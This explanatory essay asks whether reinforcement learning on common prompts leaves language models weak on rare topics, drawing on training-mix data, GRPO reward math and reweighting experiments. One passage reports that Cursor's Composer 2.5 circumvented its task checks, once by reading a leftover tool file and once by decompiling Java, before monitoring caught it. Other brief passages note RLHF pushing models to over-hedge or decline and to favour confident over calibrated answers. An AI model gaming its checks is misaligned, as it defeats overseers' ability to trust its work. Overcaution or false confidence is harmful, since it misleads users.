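# Does reinforcement learning on popular queries leave language models weak on less common topics?

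## What exactly is the claim, and what would make it true?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the last stages of training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model responds to a set of questions and tasks, a scoring system grades its responses, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can't include everything people might ask, so some subjects get a lot of this training and others get little or none.

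Many people suspect that this makes models uneven. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, said in a talk quoted in the blog post *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, "If you're in the circuits that were part of the RL, you fly." He added that you struggle outside the training data.

One version of the worry is that if developers choose RL training questions to match what users ask most, deployed models might write fluently on every topic but be competent mainly on common ones. Such a model would fix a Python error or draft a cover letter well, but it would answer a question about a small island state's fishing law badly and in the same assured tone. The usual one-line statement of the worry doesn't separate whether models have this weakness from whether RL causes it.

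### How a chatbot is made

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, much of it from the web. The resulting model can complete text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a string of stray calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages, gives the name, adds that Bush served two terms, and stops.

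Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example answers. RL generally comes next and needs a way to score answers.

For most everyday requests no program can do the scoring. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where the grader has to judge clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. So developers collect comparisons in which people, or other AI systems, pick the better of two answers, and they train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model then grades answers during RL. A request for the sum of all primes below 20 is much easier to handle: a few lines of code compare the final answer with 77 and award 1 or 0. An automatic check of this kind is a verifiable reward, and software tests play the same role for code.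 Many developers use both. DeepSeek put its 2025 reasoning model R1 through a long run of RL on reasoning problems, then a last round that combined verifiable rewards with reward models. (Many recipes also include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model that entered the stage.)

RL can use surprisingly few prompts. By Lambert's account, OpenAI used about 31,000 for the RL stage of InstructGPT, the 2022 precursor to ChatGPT, and the Tülu 3 team used roughly 10,000 for its stage with verifiable rewards. Ten thousand prompts is a tiny sample of what people ask, so the choice of prompts matters.

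### Someone has to choose the prompts

The prompt distribution is the mix from which RL draws its training prompts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of three things RL depends on, along with the starting model and the reward. In pretraining, a developer can start from whatever text is available and filter it, but RL has no such default because every prompt needs a scorer and takes computing time. The RLHF Book describes the usual choice as prompts "representative of tasks the model should be good at", which leaves the developer to decide what those tasks are.

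Difficulty matters as well as subject. During RL, a model learns nothing from a prompt it always or never solves, because every answer gets the same score. Many developers of reasoning models therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves some of the time, for example in 20–80% of attempts. A filter like that would remove questions on a rare topic if the model never gets them right, even if the developer had deliberately included them.

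Clay and colleagues found that the subjects harmed by training depended on the prompts used. They trained OLMo 3, an open model, with random scores in place of real ones. After training on 100 maths prompts, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, slipped from about 65% to 62%. After training on 10,000 mixed prompts, its scores collapsed on maths, general knowledge and instruction-following alike. Developers don't train on random scores in practice, and the two prompt sets differed in size as well as breadth, so the figures don't carry over to ordinary RL. But in the maths-only run the harm stayed mostly within the trained subject, which is roughly the reverse of the fear that training on popular topics leaves models weak on rare ones.

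A prompt set can be narrow because it follows what users ask or because it follows what a program can grade. People often treat these as the same thing, but they favour different topics. Competition maths, for example, is very easy to grade but hardly anyone asks a chatbot about it, while many users ask for holiday plans, which no program can mark. Karpathy argues, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, that code and maths have gained most because a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. Casual questions are extremely popular, so if models really do badly on them, that supports the grading explanation and, if anything, counts against the popularity one.

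A model can also do well on a subject that few of its RL prompts cover. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares RL on maths prompts, which each have one reference answer, with RL on 5,000 chat prompts, which have none and so need a reward model. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about maths and statistics, compared with 24.0% about technology and computing and 10.6% about lifestyle, food and travel. Yet the model trained on chat scored 79.2% on MATH500, a standard maths test, against 79.8% for the model trained on maths. Maths is common in pretraining text, though, so the same might not hold for a subject that rarely appears there.

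Outsiders have little information about the prompts used to train the leading commercial models. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "diverse datasets" and RL for reasoning but gives no breakdown of prompts. The matching section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", also without a breakdown.

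### Four claims that sound like one

Someone who says that RL on popular queries leaves models weak on rare topics could mean any of these:

- RL improves popular topics and leaves rare ones where they were.
- RL makes rare topics worse.
- RL makes answers on rare topics sound better than they are.
- The gap is older than RL, which only leaves it standing.

We can tell three of them apart by comparing scores from before and after RL. Suppose a model starts at 60% on popular topics and 50% on rare ones, and RL raises its score on popular topics to 80%.

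| What RL did to rare topics | Popular topics | Rare topics | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left them where they were | 60% → 80% | 50% → 50% | 10 → 30 |
| Made them worse | 60% → 80% | 50% → 42% | 10 → 38 |
| Raised them in step, leaving an older gap | 60% → 80% | 50% → 70% | 10 → 10 |

A low score on a rare topic is evidence about RL only alongside the model's scores from before RL. Suppose a tester sees only the finished model, which scores 80% on popular topics and 50% on rare ones. Those scores match the top row, but they equally match a model that began at 60% and 30% and gained 20 points on both, in which case the whole gap existed before RL. If the model had begun at 60% on both, RL would have created the whole gap.

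This rules out much of the evidence people cite. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on facts that seldom appear in training text. One study it describes found that open models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in its cases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs. That weakness is serious, but it is consistent with every row of the table. The survey offers explanations at several stages. In pretraining, a fact's average influence on the model is proportional to how often the fact appears, so rare facts start at a disadvantage. In post-training, reward models learn from small datasets that are heavily skewed towards common material. Both explanations could be true, in which case RL would widen a gap that began in pretraining.

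Lambert points to Tülu 3 on whether RL makes models worse at subjects it didn't cover. According to the book, Tülu 3's RL stage used only maths prompts, and the model kept its abilities across a broad set of tests. That result seems to fit the top row rather than the middle one. But broad tests mostly cover well-known subjects, and an average over many tests could hide a drop in an obscure subject.

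For a fair comparison, "before" has to mean the checkpoint, or saved copy, from just before RL started. Developers do have such copies; Anthropic's system card mentions "snapshots" from various points in training. Comparing against the pretrained model instead would mix the effects of RL with those of supervised fine-tuning, which include teaching the model to answer at all. Refusals can also distort the comparison. Badhe and colleagues describe RL from human feedback as pushing models to hedge or decline on obscure questions, to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. If a test counts "I don't know" as an error, a fall from 50% to 42% might reflect more caution and no loss of knowledge. Finally, whether popular and rare topics improve "in step" depends on how improvement is measured. Going from 60% to 80% on popular topics and from 50% to 70% on rare ones is a 20-point gain for each, but it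 removes half of the errors on popular topics and only two-fifths of those on rare ones.

Even a clear result would show only that RL in general caused the change, not that the popularity of the prompts did. To test the effect of popularity, a developer would need a second RL run from the same checkpoint with a more even mix of subjects. If the score on rare topics stayed at 50% in that run too, the popularity of the prompts was not the cause.

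The table doesn't cover the claim about sounding better. Suppose accuracy on rare topics is 50% both before and after RL, but the share of wrong answers that readers believe rises from 40% to 60%. Accuracy scores would stay the same, but users would be worse off. Detecting this requires measuring how convincing the answers are, separately from whether they are right, both before and after RL. Lambert warns in his slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* that preference data can give too much weight to supportive, confident answers over accurate and calibrated ones. Reward models learn from that data, so RL could make answers more convincing. The tendency to hedge that Badhe and colleagues describe would instead make answers sound less sure. So the direction of the effect isn't obvious in advance, and it might differ between models.

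### Two meanings of "coverage"

Papers on RL use "coverage" in two largely unrelated senses. The one that matters for rare topics is domain coverage, which is how evenly a model's competence extends across subjects, languages and kinds of task. Some researchers work on this directly. *TARS* (2026), a paper on recognising rare classes of image, describes one earlier method that accounts for how common each domain is in the training data, and another that balances RL across clinical fields.

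Sampling coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Researchers measure it with pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for a small pretrained model on five benchmarks. The model solved 19% of the problems in one attempt (pass@1) and 63% at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). After a standard form of RL, these figures were 43% and 69%. RL more than doubled pass@1 but raised pass@32 by only six percentage points, so much of the gain came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally.

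Researchers disagree about whether RL can shrink sampling coverage. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, found that after ordinary RL a model could stop solving problems it had previously solved only rarely. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) tested models on 1,060 new competition problems and reports small but statistically well-supported losses in two models of 1.5 billion parameters, and no supported loss in two models of 7 billion. In *AuXSpec* (2026), where the task is to write formal specifications for programs, the model with RL solved 33 problems within 256 attempts that the model without it did not, and missed only one that the other model solved. A model's total score can also stay similar while the set of problems it solves changes. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that, averaged over five maths tests, one small model stopped solving 6.3% of the problems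 after RL and started solving a different 5.4%.

All of these results come from maths or programming, so a drop in "coverage" there doesn't show that a model has become worse at Welsh or rare diseases. Pass@k with a large k also differs greatly from what users experience. A model that gets a question right once in 50 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 256. The question then counts as solved, even though a user who asks once gets a wrong answer 49 times out of 50. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) adds that when answers are plain numbers, enough attempts will eventually hit the right one by luck. For rare topics, pass@1 measured separately for each subject is more informative.

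Sampling does matter for rare topics in one way, because RL can only reward answers that the model produces. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for reciting a particular film quotation, with no credit for a near miss. One model that initially produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. A smaller one that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, but nearly 50% when the reward gave partial credit for coming close. Similarly, if a model almost never answers correctly on an obscure subject, adding prompts on that subject might do little unless the scoring can also reward answers that are partly right.

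## Do developers really train on the questions people ask most?

Some do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built the RL tasks for one of its models around its users' most common requests. But in the full published list of RL prompts for Olmo 3, a general-purpose open model, about half are maths or programming problems, which make up a much smaller part of what people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed figures on what their users ask but no breakdown of their RL prompts, so outsiders can't check whether these companies train on the most common questions.

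### What people ask

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study done with OpenAI, used a language model to sort ChatGPT messages into 24 kinds of request. Nearly 80% of messages were for practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice (28.3%), writing (28.1%) or seeking information (21.3%). Computer programming made up 4.2%. Technical help, which also includes calculation and data analysis, fell from nearly 12% to about 5% over the year to mid-2025. According to Search Engine Journal, writing also fell, from 36% to 24%, and practical guidance became the largest category at 29%.

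The same three uses still led in August 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media, the fastest-growing use, made up 7.8% of messages that month. But these figures leave out a lot of programming. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which now runs to September 2026, covers personal accounts and excludes business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that Codex is probably taking technical work away from ChatGPT.

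Anthropic's users ask for code much more often than OpenAI's. In February 2026, coding made up 35% of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, according to The Decoder. That is about eight times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the counting methods probably don't explain such a large difference.

The mix of queries also changes quickly. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the share of computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai fell by 18% from August 2025, while it rose by 14% in the interface that programmers use to build on Claude. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in several countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up, many of them after a Super Bowl advertising campaign. A developer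 who wanted RL prompts to match traffic would have to choose which product and month to match.

None of this shows which subjects are rare, because OpenAI's categories describe kinds of request. In its published instructions, OpenAI tells its classifier to pick the "capability the user is clearly interested in". A question about a film star's age and one about a small island state's fishing law would both count as requests for specific information. The samples are also too small to show which subjects are rare. In the first release OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month, so a subject raised in one message in 100,000 would appear about once in a month's sample. Rare work activities go into an "other" group, partly to protect privacy.

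Uncommon requests together make up a large share of use. Anthropic (2026) found that use of Claude.ai spread across more tasks between November 2025 and February 2026. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic to 19%, which left about four-fifths of use outside the top ten. If models really are weak on uncommon requests, the weakness could affect many people even though each request is unusual.

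Use can also be very lopsided within one kind of request, such as role-play. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab, found this while collecting chat prompts for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the name Natsuki appeared 1,284 times in a draft set of 57,819 prompts, and the names Monika, Sayori and Yuri appeared between 957 and 1,243 times each. All four are characters in one video game, *Doki Doki Literature Club*. Beyond the six most common names, no character appeared more than 60 times. Much of this role-play came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, whose users may not be typical. Training on the prompts in these proportions would have given Olmo 3 a great deal of practice at one game, but Ai2 kept at most ten mentions of any character.

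### Developers who follow their users

Training on what customers ask goes back at least to InstructGPT. OpenAI took the roughly 31,000 prompts for its RL stage from requests that customers had typed into an online test page for its models. Nearly half of customers' requests were for new text, such as a story or an advert, and about an eighth were open questions. Using these requests was practical at the time because a reward model scored every answer, so OpenAI didn't need questions that a program could mark. Even then, the prompts followed traffic only loosely, because OpenAI removed near-duplicates and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user.

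More recently, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) described a model that does only software engineering. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and continued its pretraining on data that was mostly code. It then ran RL on coding tasks in a close copy of its own product. Scores depended on whether the code was correct, how succinct it was and whether it followed good engineering practice.

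Cursor chose the training tasks to form "a problem distribution that reflects the most common use cases". Most requests end in changes to code, but according to the report, users also commonly ask Composer to answer questions, write plans, fix version-control problems and monitor long-running jobs. The tasks cover many kinds of work that popular coding benchmarks leave out.

Cursor's training comes close to the premise, but in later stages Cursor gave extra weight to harder problems, so the mix no longer matched what users ask. It identified these problems by how many turns the model took and how much the model wrote while thinking. Harder problems aren't necessarily rare, since a common type of request can be hard.

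Cursor also describes the mix in two ways. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, the company's short summary, Rush says the problems reflect "the full range of what developers ask Composer to do". The difference matters for rare requests because a random sample of all requests would include them about as often as users make them, whereas a set built around the most common uses might include none.

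Cursor trained its next model, Composer 2.5, on tasks further removed from its users' requests. During RL, Composer began to get most of its training problems right, so the company selected harder tasks and created new ones as training went on. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model in training has to rebuild it, with the program's existing tests used to check the result. These tasks start from real code, but no user asked for them. Cursor's experience suggests that a model can reach a point where popular requests teach it little more, and that its developer may then have good reason to train it on other tasks.

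(Cursor has a separate method that uses Cursor users' live responses as reward signals.)

Composer is limited evidence about general chatbots, however. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes the team as specialising the model around real use of Cursor. For a product like that, a rare topic might be an old programming language or an unusual database, and the model doesn't need to know about unrelated subjects such as fishing law.

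### What Olmo 3 trained on

Ai2 published the number of RL prompts from each source for two versions of Olmo 3. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Grouping the sources by type gives these totals:

| Type of prompt | Think | Instruct | How Ai2 scores the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) | A program compares the final answer with a reference |
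| Programming | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) | A program runs tests |
| Instructions with checkable limits | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) | A program checks each limit |
| General chat | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) | Another language model grades it |
| Total | 104,869 | 171,950 | |

A program can mark the answers to about 80% of the Think prompts and 71% of the Instruct prompts. Maths and programming together make up about half of each set. If Ai2 had matched the Think set to the mix of messages in the 2025 ChatGPT study, about 4,400 prompts would have been about programming. It used more than five times as many. Maths is harder to compare because the study counts homework help as tutoring, which made up about 10% of messages across all subjects. But even if every tutoring message had been about maths or programming, tutoring and technical help combined would account for only about 15% of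 messages in mid-2025.

A topic's share of the prompts is only a rough measure of its influence on training. Ai2's method weights every token (a word or piece of a word) equally within a batch, so a long answer has more influence than a short one. If maths answers are longer than chat answers, maths influences the Think model more than you would expect from its 29% share of the prompts.

WildChat is the only source in the list that is a log of people's conversations with chatbots. It supplied 7% of the Think prompts and 11% of the Instruct prompts. Besides capping the role-play characters, Ai2 took only English conversations and left out requests that needed reasoning, such as maths and code. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Ai2's rules would have kept even common everyday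 questions out of the WildChat portion if they were asked in Portuguese, for example.

User conversations played a larger part in the stage before RL, when Ai2 used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without having it generate and score new ones. WildChat supplied about 20% of the 200,000 prompts used for the Think model in this stage. If training on popular requests makes Olmo 3 uneven, some of the effect might therefore come from post-training before RL, and comparing the model just before and just after RL would miss that part.

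Olmo 3's chat prompts also include college-level exam questions with answers from experts in many subjects, which make up about 7% of each set. This source doesn't favor popular topics or questions that are easy to mark. A language model compares each response with the expert's answer. These questions seem the most likely part of the mix to help with less common academic subjects, but they are in English and wouldn't cover most local or practical knowledge.

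Some of Ai2's filters could reduce training on rare topics. Ai2 had a smaller model generate eight answers to each chat prompt from an older Ai2 dataset, then dropped prompts whose answers, on average, shared almost no wording with the reference answer. This was meant to remove noisy and overly difficult examples, but it could also remove questions on obscure subjects. Ai2 also cut back on some maths tasks that were especially hard for the model.

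To choose the mix, Ai2 considered what a program could mark and also ran short trials with individual datasets to see how each changed the model's test scores. For the final run it aimed for roughly equal amounts from each domain, with a little more maths and instruction-following because these had seemed most effective in the trials. This is sensible, but it makes the mix depend on what the tests cover. A dataset that improved answers about Welsh history wouldn't stand out unless one of the tests covered that subject.

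### Why easy marking matters so much

Ai2's earlier model had a similar emphasis. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks such as maths and instruction-following. This is broader than the maths-only stage that Lambert's book describes, so the model's steady scores on other tests are slightly weaker evidence about training on one subject. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that verifiable tasks are attractive because a program can check the answers exactly, so the reward is reliable and the model can't directly manipulate it.

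Models sometimes find ways around the check. While rebuilding deleted features, Composer 2.5 found a leftover file from a code-checking tool and used it to work out what a missing function had looked like. In another case, it took apart compiled Java code to reconstruct software it needed. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring tools. Even so, a test suite is a much firmer standard than a reward model's score for a holiday plan.

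Developers can use popular requests in RL when a program can check part of the response. If someone asks for a complaint letter of under 150 words that doesn't mention lawyers, a program can count the words and search for "lawyer". Olmo 3's instruction-following prompts work this way, with up to five such limits each. But the program can't tell whether the letter is persuasive, so a model could train on many writing requests and improve mainly at obeying limits.

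Even within programming, the tasks that are easy to grade differ from the tasks people bring. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared 14,603 real requests to coding agents from June and July 2026 with SWE-bench, a well-known test in which models fix problems reported in open-source software. The real requests covered a much wider range of work than SWE-bench, which leaned heavily towards fixing bugs. According to *One to More, More to One* (2026), bug fixes make up 87.0% of tasks in the widely used SWE-bench Verified and 47.3% in the newer SWE-bench Pro.

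Training tasks can have the same slant as those tests. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding model that learned from automatically generated tasks. In the first batch, 85.2% of the tasks were bug fixes and none involved refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. In the next three batches, 17–20% were feature requests and 8–15% were refactoring, but bug fixes remained the largest group. One likely reason is that bug fixes are easy to mark, because a test that failed before the fix should pass afterwards. Writing a test for whether code has become easier to read is much harder.

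Developers are finding ways to grade more of what people want, though. Cursor deletes features from existing code and has the model rebuild them, so the tests are already available. Epoch AI, a research group, describes training environments that imitate office software. In a copy of Excel, for example, a model might have to build a table of revenue by region, and a program compares the result with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. As these methods spread, developers will be able to check more of the office tasks people commonly request. It is less obvious how the methods would help with advice about a difficult relative, or with a question on an obscure subject for which nobody has prepared a reliable answer.

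### What the largest developers don't publish

The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 don't break down RL prompts by subject. They also omit how many prompts come from users, which ones the companies filter out, and how the mix changes during training. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether these models' RL is more like Cursor's or Ai2's. The large labs might also use far more prompts than Ai2 did, in quite different proportions.

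OpenAI's published usage data excludes people who have opted out of having their data used for training, according to its overview of the Signals project (OpenAI, 2026). The figures therefore describe users whose conversations OpenAI may train on. They don't show whether OpenAI uses any of those conversations for reinforcement learning, or whether it keeps them in their original proportions.

Knowing the proportions would be of limited help for very rare subjects, because most of them would have no RL prompts of their own under almost any mix in a set the size of Olmo 3 Think's. If such a set matched traffic exactly, a subject that accounts for one message in 100,000 would get about one prompt. A developer could give it ten, but there may be tens of thousands of subjects like it, and ten prompts on each would take several times as many prompts as the whole set contains. How well a model handles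 rare subjects after RL therefore depends largely on how training on other questions changes its answers.

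## How does training on some questions change answers to others?

A language model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every question. When RL changes them to improve answers about Python, answers about fishing law can change too, even if no training prompt mentioned fishing. The effect depends largely on which prompts produce the biggest updates and on how similarly the model processes the trained question and the new one.

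### What RL increases

Most RL for language models tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J = E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀) ]

Here x is a prompt and y is the model's answer to it. E means an average over prompts from the prompt distribution, which papers usually call D, and over the model's answers. The reward r(x, y) might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. π is the set of probabilities that the model in training gives to possible answers, and π₀ is the same for the model just before RL. KL(π, π₀) measures how far those probabilities have moved on the prompt, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Clay and colleagues use the same objective but scale the reward instead of the penalty.

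Suppose a model gives a right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 10%. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The KL term for this change is about 0.37, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, far less than the 0.4 gain in reward.

Both the reward and the KL penalty are averages over the training prompts, D. If a topic doesn't appear in D, RL gives no reward for good answers on it, and the penalty doesn't measure whether those answers have changed. The penalty protects the topic only indirectly, by limiting how much the model's answers change on the prompts in D.

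Some researchers leave out the KL penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which trains a model to get out of simulated rooms, uses neither the penalty nor a reference copy of the model. But *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL at the scale of a trillion parameters, reports that removing the penalty made the reward crash.

Because J is an average, a domain with 30% of the prompts supplies 30% of it. The domain's influence on the weights can be much larger or smaller than that. For a right-or-wrong reward, a little algebra gives the average update from one prompt, leaving the KL penalty aside:

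update = p(1 − p) × (direction of right answers − direction of wrong answers)

The pass rate p is the share of attempts that succeed. Each "direction" is the average change to the model's parameters that would make those answers more likely. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward, which is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. So a domain's weight in the update is roughly its share of the prompts multiplied by the variance of its reward.

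Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved more generally that the average update from a prompt has an upper limit, which shrinks to zero as the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards does. This holds even if the model's answers are uniformly bad. In three of the seven text datasets they tested, many prompts had low rewards with almost no variation, and RL did little to raise those rewards. The models, GPT-2 and T5-base, are very small by today's standards, but the proof doesn't depend on model size.

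### Why mastered questions stop counting

In a popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, a group with six right answers out of eight has an average of 0.75. Each right answer is 0.25 above average and becomes more likely, while each wrong one is 0.75 below and becomes less likely. Standard GRPO also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation.

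If all eight answers are right, the average is 1 and every difference from it is zero, so the prompt contributes only through the KL penalty. The same happens if all eight are wrong. *LEEPS* (2026) calls both kinds of prompt "trivial", though a question the model always gets wrong can still matter to the person asking it.

| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that a group of eight gives no signal |
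|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.25 | under 1% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% |

Suppose 90% of prompts are on popular topics, 10% are on a less common one, and the model starts with a 50% pass rate on both. Popular topics then have 90% of the weight in the update. If the pass rate on popular topics reaches 99% while the other stays at 50%, the popular share of the weight falls to about 26% and the less common topic's share rises to about 74%, at least in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation.

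In practice, all the answers in a group often get the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a run on competition maths problems with groups of eight answers, and this happened in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps. The figure rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked at 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. As expected, the reward signal vanished on these problems and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

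Popular questions with checkable answers eventually stop changing the model much, so continuing to train on them mostly wastes computing time. This weakens the simplest version of the worry that training on popular questions leaves models weak on less common topics.

But the argument about mastered questions applies much less to many popular requests, such as holiday plans. These need a reward model, which gives finer scores than right or wrong. Suppose four answers score 0.90 and four score 0.91. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so these differences count exactly as much as if four answers had scored 0 and four had scored 1. Popular chat prompts could therefore keep changing the model long after its answers have become about as good as they will get.

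A rare topic gets little help from being very difficult. Multiplying a 10% share by the variance at a pass rate of 0.1% leaves almost nothing. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) adds that the update is also noisiest when successes are very rare, because it depends on only one or two successful answers. Uncommon topics gain most from this weighting if the model is already fairly good at them.

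Developers can make tasks a model has mastered useful for training again by increasing their difficulty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* used games that originally allowed 20 steps, enough for every attempt to win. For training, it lowered the limit to between four and seven steps, so some attempts failed. Cursor's harder coding tasks presumably help Composer for the same reason.

Another option is to discard the uninformative groups. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes how DAPO, a widely used method, drops groups whose rewards are all equal and adds new prompts to keep the batch full. In *Where Groups Split* (2026), Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues try to predict which prompts will be useful. They first train on a small sample, because one prompt might keep producing mixed groups while another with the same initial pass rate soon becomes easy.

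Dropping groups that give no signal also changes the mix of subjects. Suppose a developer divides prompts equally between two subjects, and 80% of the first subject's groups and 20% of the second's give no signal. After filtering, the first subject makes up only a fifth of the batch. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, found that visual-pattern puzzles written out as text produced many more groups with no signal than logic puzzles did. The visual-pattern puzzles therefore had less influence than the developer's chosen proportions implied.

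Even share multiplied by variation is only a rough guide, because the weights respond more strongly to some tasks than to others. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) reports that when tasks were sampled equally, the squared size of the updates from coding was up to 15 times that from competition maths. For basic arithmetic, it was up to 33 times that from harder maths sets. Despite its large updates, coding improved less than most of the other tasks.

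Differences in reward variation didn't explain the imbalance between tasks either, though they helped explain changes within each task. When Wu and colleagues gave more training to the tasks with larger updates, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the mixed set of tasks fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. A published list of training prompts like Olmo 3's is therefore a poor measure of what changed the model most.

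### Can developers correct for popularity?

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, ran one of the most direct tests of an uneven mix of training prompts. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on 4,000 prompts from four domains: maths, film reviews, factual questions and school science. In one run, each domain made up 25% of the prompts. In each of the other runs, one domain made up 75% and the remaining three about 8% each.

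| Test | Domain has 25% of prompts | Domain has 75% | Domain has about 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89.6% | 90.9% | 87.8–89.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 57.9% | 59.0% | 55.3–56.9% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 23.8% | 24.4% | 22.5–23.5% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.9% | 16.6% | 13.9–14.2% |
| School science (ARC) | 47.4% | 48.3% | 45.9–46.6% |

The results all fit the worry, but the effects are small. Cutting a domain's share by two thirds lowered scores by at most 2.7 points, and some of these differences might be noise.

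The model's average was 42.8% before RL and between 45.8% and 46.4% after the uneven runs. So the uneven mixes slowed average improvement but didn't reverse it, although scores in one domain could have fallen. Even an 8% share is about 330 prompts, while a truly rare topic might have none.

DISCO, Zhou and colleagues' method, multiplies each reward by two weights. The domain weight they prefer is log(1 + 1/s), where s is the domain's share of the prompts. This weight is 0.85 for a domain with 75% of the prompts and 2.57 for one with 8.3%. The larger domain has nine times as many prompts, so it still has about three times the total weight. Weighting by 1/s would give both domains equal total weight, but it produced lower average scores in their tests.

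The difficulty weight is roughly one divided by the share of answers in the group that were right. If one of four answers is right, the weight is about 4, and if three are right, it is about 1.3. DISCO skips the division by standard deviation, which would cancel these weights. If every answer is wrong, the weight becomes huge, but the prompt has no effect because the differences in reward are zero.

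DISCO had the best average score in five of the six models tested. The biggest gain was for Qwen3-0.6B, whose average over the uneven mixes rose from 36.5% with ordinary GRPO to 40.9% with DISCO. When factual questions made up 75% of that model's training, DISCO raised its film-review score from 57.9% to 82.6% and its competition maths score from 22.3% to 35.7%. DISCO sometimes scored lower than ordinary GRPO on the dominant subject. With mostly maths training, the school maths score was 55.2% under DISCO and 58.9% under ordinary GRPO.

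These gains might seem to show that popularity was the problem, but the domain weight did little by itself. Zhou and colleagues tested it separately on three models:

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Domain weight only | Difficulty weight only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.2% | 45.9% | 46.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.0% | 65.0% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 26.3% | 27.0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |

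If a domain's small share were the main reason for its weak results, correcting for that share should have helped more consistently. Weighting by both frequency and difficulty did better on Qwen2.5-0.5B than weighting by either alone, so frequency may still matter in combination with difficulty. The experiments used small models, exact-match answers and domains with known labels. Labelling everything people ask a chatbot would be much harder, and weighting can't help a domain that has no prompts.

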